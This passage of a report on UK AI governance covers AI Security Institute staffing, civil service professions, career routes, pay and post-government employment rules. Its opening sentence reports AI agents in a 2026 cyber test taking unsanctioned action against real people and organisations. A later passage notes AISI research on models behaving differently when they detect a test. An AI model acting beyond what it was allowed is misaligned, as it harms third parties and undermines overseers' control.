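Hiring technical staff doesn't remove operational risk, though. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 cyber test in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

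However expert its staff, AISI also has no legal power to make companies share their models, and getting that power would take legislation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that in September 2026 the White House asked leading labs to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The companies restored access after 17 days. AISI had more than enough people to run the tests in the meantime, but its access depended on decisions by the White House and the labs.

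The researchers' influence on policy is harder to judge. Ministers may read AISI's findings closely and still choose not to legislate, because they want AI companies to invest in Britain or want to avoid a quarrel with the United States. Counts of researchers, tests or vulnerabilities can't show whether ministers considered the findings or ignored them.

### Has the rest of government followed?

Parts of the model have spread. The Commission says it now takes the same approach to exceptions for other organisations, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar institutes in ten other countries. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced the prime minister's new AI Taskforce, which Ilott now leads and Patrick Vallance chairs. The taskforce has a scientist as chair and a career official in charge of the staff, which is close to the arrangement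 of 2023.

Policy officials still far outnumbered technologists across DSIT while AISI was growing. According to the Institute for Government, 44% of the core department's 2,275 staff in early 2024 belonged to the policy profession and 6% to the digital and data profession. AISI's 23 researchers would have made up about 1% of the total. The balance changed when the Government Digital Service, which builds and runs online services, moved to DSIT from the Cabinet Office with around 930 people.

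The Incubator for AI, a team that builds AI tools for the public sector, also moved to DSIT and became part of the Government Digital Service, while AISI kept its own name and leaders. The two teams need some of the same skills, but the Incubator's work is much closer to that of other government technologists, so it fitted more naturally with them.

Across the civil service, the digital and data profession has grown by 152% since 2016, compared with 116% for the policy profession. In the latest year it grew by 13.5%, against 5.7% for policy. But because it started smaller, it has added fewer people since 2016, roughly 17,000 compared with 19,000 for policy, based on each profession's share of the workforce. Some of the increase may only reflect officials getting better at recording which profession they belong to.

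Most digital staff maintain websites, databases and payment systems, and few could test a frontier model. The digital profession makes up 5.3% of the civil service, short of the 6% that the previous government wanted by 2025. Ministers now want one official in ten to work in technology and digital roles by 2030, a target they could meet without hiring another AI researcher.

AISI shows that the government can overcome the barriers to entry in one favoured unit. There is no comparison group, such as a department that tried to hire researchers at the same time without a summit to prepare for or the prime minister's attention. The closest comparison is Cummings's attempt three years earlier, which also had Downing Street's backing. He planned a new unit there that would use data to shape policy and monitor departments. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *How Dominic Cummings wasted the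 greatest opportunity of his life* (2020) found that the only tangible result of his advert for "weirdos and misfits" was the hiring and rapid firing of two men. It is a hostile account that draws on interviews with 17 contractors, former officials and members of his team.

That verdict is too harsh if it covers his whole ambition, because Downing Street did get a data science team, which later helped the Taskforce with computing power. But the advert's failure suggests that political backing isn't enough to attract technical people. Several technical leaders and entrepreneurs told 1843 magazine, which worked with the Bureau on the investigation, that they had turned down government digital projects, some because they didn't want to help deliver Brexit. The Taskforce was recruiting from a field where many people already thought governments should be testing these models. A department that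 needs machine learning specialists to detect errors in farm payments would have to attract them some other way.

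## What does this mean for someone planning a career in AI governance?

People who want to influence how the UK governs AI can do research at AISI, take a policy job in DSIT or Downing Street, join government temporarily from another employer, or advise it from outside. The table compares one recent example of each:

- a June 2026 vacancy in the AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*
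- a post on AI and copyright in DSIT's *Senior Policy Advisor*, from August 2026
- the 2026/27 DSIT Fellowship
- a 2025 vacancy at ControlAI, which campaigns on extinction risks from AI

| Example | What applicants need | Length | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI researcher or engineer | Visible technical work and experience with large language models | Not stated | £85,000–£95,000 for a typical hire |
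| DSIT copyright adviser | Policy or similar experience, plus some knowledge of a relevant field | Not stated | £44,620–£52,090 |
| DSIT Fellow | An established career, a current employer and a link to a partner body | 12 months, part-time | Existing salary |
| ControlAI policy adviser | A degree and two years in Parliament, the civil service or similar work | Permanent | £55,000–£85,000 |

### What each route offers

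AISI's researchers have access that few other people have. The team in the table studies, among other things, whether AI models behave differently when they detect a test. It gets early access to several companies' models and to their reasoning traces, the text a model produces while working through a problem. Someone at a single lab would normally see only that lab's models and traces. The team also reviews companies' safety cases, their arguments that a system is safe enough to release, so its work can directly affect the companies' decisions.

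The advert lists no degree requirement. AISI looks for publications, blog posts or other public work, and for people who can direct AI agents and check the results. Nitarshan Rajkumar, for example, joined DSIT partway through a PhD. Some technical posts have a minimum stay. *Cyber Security researcher*, an undated AISI advert, asked for at least 24 months at four days a week.

Policy officials work closer to ministers. The copyright adviser gathers evidence from AI developers and rights holders and turns it into advice for ministers. Applicants need some understanding of AI, digital technology, intellectual property, copyright or the creative industries, so an expert in music licensing could get the job while knowing little about AI. Knowledge of AI was only desirable for DSIT's *AI Industry Opportunities Senior Advisor* vacancy in September 2026.

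The AI Security Institute's own policy jobs vary more. Its *Transformative AI Engagement Officer* needed a deep understanding of AI technology, for a salary starting at £40,415. Its *Strategy Lead*, starting at £54,415, had to be a "seasoned Whitehall operator", but a background in AI policy was optional. The second job is more senior, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that Whitehall experience pays better than AI knowledge outside research posts. Applicants for the strategy job had to write a two-page ministerial briefing on AI, and could use AI to write it if they explained which model they used and how they prompted it.

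Fellowships bring in knowledge that policy teams lack. DSIT was recruiting a copyright adviser who didn't need to know much about AI at the same time as it was looking for a fellow with a background in frontier AI to advise on copyright. Another fellow would help the Government Chief Scientific Adviser form a view of where frontier AI is heading. In the 2025/26 round, DSIT asked fellows to work two or three days a week, which over a year comes to about five to seven months of full-time work. A team that relies on fellows loses their knowledge when they leave each year, though new fellows bring more.

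This route is mostly closed to newcomers. DSIT Fellows must be mid- or late-career employees with a connection to one of nine organisations, such as the Royal Society or techUK, so students and self-employed consultants are ineligible. Younger academics can apply for *Sector transition*, a policy fellowship from UKRI, the main public funder of research. UKRI (2026) reported about six applicants for each place in 2025, and as many as 16 for some.

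The No10 Innovation Fellowship is the exception on length and pay. Downing Street's data science team, 10DS, runs it for people who can build AI systems. Fellows can join directly on £85,000 to £150,000, usually for a year, and work on the prime minister's current priorities. Selection includes a four-hour technical test and a code review.

Outside advisers range from eminent scientists to people early in their careers. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, sits on the AI Security Institute's advisory board. ControlAI's adviser tries to persuade MPs. In July 2026, the Alan Turing Institute offered £54,612 to £58,482 for a fixed-term post in its defence and security programme, which works closely with government. Unlike serving officials, outsiders can usually criticise ministers in public. But they don't normally see unreleased models or unannounced policy, so they may spend months arguing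 against a plan that ministers have already dropped.

Adverts are good evidence of what employers ask for and pay, but not of who gets the job. AISI encourages people who are unsure whether they meet its criteria to apply anyway.

### The specialist career ceiling

Technical specialists in the civil service often have to become managers to get promoted. The Institute for Government has found that there are too few senior technical posts without management duties. Someone who is very good at testing models may end up managing staff and budgets instead, or return to the private sector.

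The AI Security Institute (AISI) has at least raised the maximum pay for technical staff. Its technical salaries combine ordinary civil service base pay with a "technical allowance". At level 7, the top of the scale, the base is £71,525 and the allowance £73,475, for a total of £145,000. Level 6 has the same base, so a specialist who moves up to level 7 gets a larger allowance without needing a higher base grade. AISI offered a manager of three analytical teams £71,525 to £79,440, which is at least £65,560 less than the level 7 specialist earns.

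It is less clear whether specialists at that level can avoid managing people, because the advert doesn't describe the duties at each level. But in January 2026 the AI Security Institute advertised for a deputy director to lead staff and oversee delivery alongside its research directors, which suggests that it tries to relieve its scientists of some management. Its chief research officer's salary, far above the director's, also suggests that a specialist there can reach the most senior level.

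Much less seems to be changing elsewhere. AISI can pay these salaries because the jobs are outside the standard pay framework for government digital staff. A level 4 researcher's base pay is £44,195, almost the same as the copyright adviser's starting salary of £44,620. If the researcher took that policy job and lost the allowance, their pay would fall by about half. The allowance helps AISI keep its researchers, but it also discourages them from joining the teams that advise ministers.

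The top AI job in DSIT still suits someone with broad experience. According to Civil Service World's *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*, the director general also covers quantum computing, semiconductors, robotics, engineering biology and advanced materials. Ollie Ilott, the interim director general at the time, had risen through general Whitehall posts.

A specialist can still have influence without running a department. *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025) reported that Jade Leung would report directly to the prime minister and the science secretary while continuing to work at AISI. But there is only one such post, so it isn't a realistic career plan for most specialists.

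### Whether to keep moving

Published career advice is often older than the job adverts and rests mainly on experience and judgement. *Policy-oriented government jobs*, by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on high-impact careers, lists three ways into the civil service: the Fast Stream graduate programme, a department's own graduate scheme, or a direct application for a particular job. It names two departments with their own schemes, but one of them, the Department for International Development, closed in 2020.

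*FAQ UK civil service job applications*, a question-and-answer thread, advises that experience in the subject helps but usually isn't essential. That is still true of many DSIT policy jobs, but not of the engagement post at AISI. The thread also says the civil service doesn't sponsor work visas, which is out of date for AISI's technical roles.

Advisers disagree more about what to do after getting in. One view is that officials should specialise in policy work itself. This has some appeal because people in the field are unsure which strategies are best, as 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination* acknowledges. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to regulation may find that governments have abandoned it. Antonia Romeo, the cabinet secretary, also says variety is one of the job's attractions.

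The Institute for Government puts more weight on staying. Its programme director, Alex Thomas, said at a panel that officials needed a sense of progression within a job so that they would stay long enough to achieve something (Allott, 2025, *‘We need a sensible conversation about pay and career paths’*). He complained that officials gain more by changing jobs constantly than by spending five years in the same post. If he is right, an official who stays longer in a job may help the government but set back their own career somewhat.

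One way to reconcile the two is to change jobs but keep the subject, which is the idea behind "policy anchors". Suppose one official spends two years on AI, two on prisons and two on fisheries. Another spends two years on AI in DSIT, two on deepfakes in the Home Office and two on AI in the Cabinet Office. They have moved equally often, but after six years the first has two years of AI experience and the second has six.

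A team loses as much knowledge of its own past work when the second official leaves as when the first does. If an AI team's members all stay exactly two years and their start dates are spread evenly, the average member has been there for one year on any given day. If they all arrive knowing nothing about AI, they also average one year of AI experience. If they are all on six-year AI careers like the second official's, evenly split between their first, second and third posts, they average three. That team has three times the AI experience, but its members still remember only a year of its work on average, so they may understand the technology well without knowing why their predecessors rejected a particular rule.

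An official can therefore do a lot to build their own expertise, but much less to preserve their team's institutional memory. Good records would help. Thomas blamed some of the civil service's memory problems on a "collapse of data management".

Someone who has spent six years in jobs with AI in the title may also have learned less than those titles suggest. Copyright, deepfakes and the risks of frontier models need different knowledge, and an official could work on all three without learning how to judge a safety test. AISI's engagement officer has a better chance of learning this, because the job involves working with researchers to turn their findings into briefings and demonstrations.

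Learning on the job may be getting harder. In *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence* (2025), the Institute for Government argues that language models make officials' expertise more valuable, because someone has to catch the models' mistakes and supply knowledge that nobody has written down. But junior officials have traditionally learned a subject by gathering and summarising evidence, the work models do best. The Institute suggests reserving some of these tasks for junior staff, or having senior officials train them more like apprentices. Models have improved a great deal since the paper was published, so the problem is probably worse now. A junior official might do better to choose a manager who knows AI well over a slightly more impressive job title.

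### Moving between companies and government

An official who hopes to work for an AI company may treat it leniently, and one who has just joined a company may use what they learned in government. The *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* are meant to limit both risks. They normally apply for one year after someone leaves the civil service, or two years for senior officials.

Below the most senior grades, people need permission to join a new employer only in certain cases, such as when they have worked on policy that affects it, had official dealings with it in their last two years in government, or seen its competitors' commercially sensitive information. A researcher who had tested models from several labs would almost certainly need permission to join any of them. For up to two years after someone leaves, the department can make them wait before starting the new job, ban them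 from lobbying government, or keep them off particular work. It may pay them while they wait, but this isn't guaranteed.

Under the guidance to the *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, returning to a former profession counts in an applicant's favour, because they had relevant experience before joining the civil service. A researcher going back to an AI lab may therefore get easier terms than a policy official joining one for the first time, even if the researcher has closer ties to the company. Applicants moving to an academic post only need to fill in a shorter form.

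Secondments are harder to police because the person never leaves their original employer. 10DS repays the employer up to £85,000, as does the scheme in C2D3's *Open Source AI Fellowship Call 2025*. A company that pays someone £200,000 a year would have to cover the other £115,000 while that person worked inside government. DSIT's fellows must follow the Civil Service Code, which requires integrity and impartiality, but the rules on later jobs are written for people leaving the civil service. Those rules expressly cover officials seconded to other organisations but don't mention outsiders seconded to government. The Tony Blair Institute seconded someone to DSIT, and Shone reported that the Ellison Institute of Technology had also sent senior staff there.

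Openness about outside interests helps. In May 2026 the government's Sovereign AI unit published *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) when it appointed a new managing partner. But a declaration only discloses a conflict, and someone still has to keep the appointee away from the decisions that conflict affects.

The rules on jobs after government may soon change. Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office “should explore sanctions” for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (2026) reported that the Ethics and Integrity Commission, a standards watchdog, had called for stronger rules. In *Advising on exits* (2026), the Civil Service Commission announced audits of how departments handle cases below the top grades, where most AI researchers and policy advisers work. It also promised a review, and on 17 November it published its recommendations for modernising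 the rules. The Institute for Government's *Modernising post-government employment rules is long overdue* treats reform as part of opening up the civil service to outsiders. Anyone thinking of spending a year or two in government should ask about the rules before accepting a job, since the rules may affect where they can work next.
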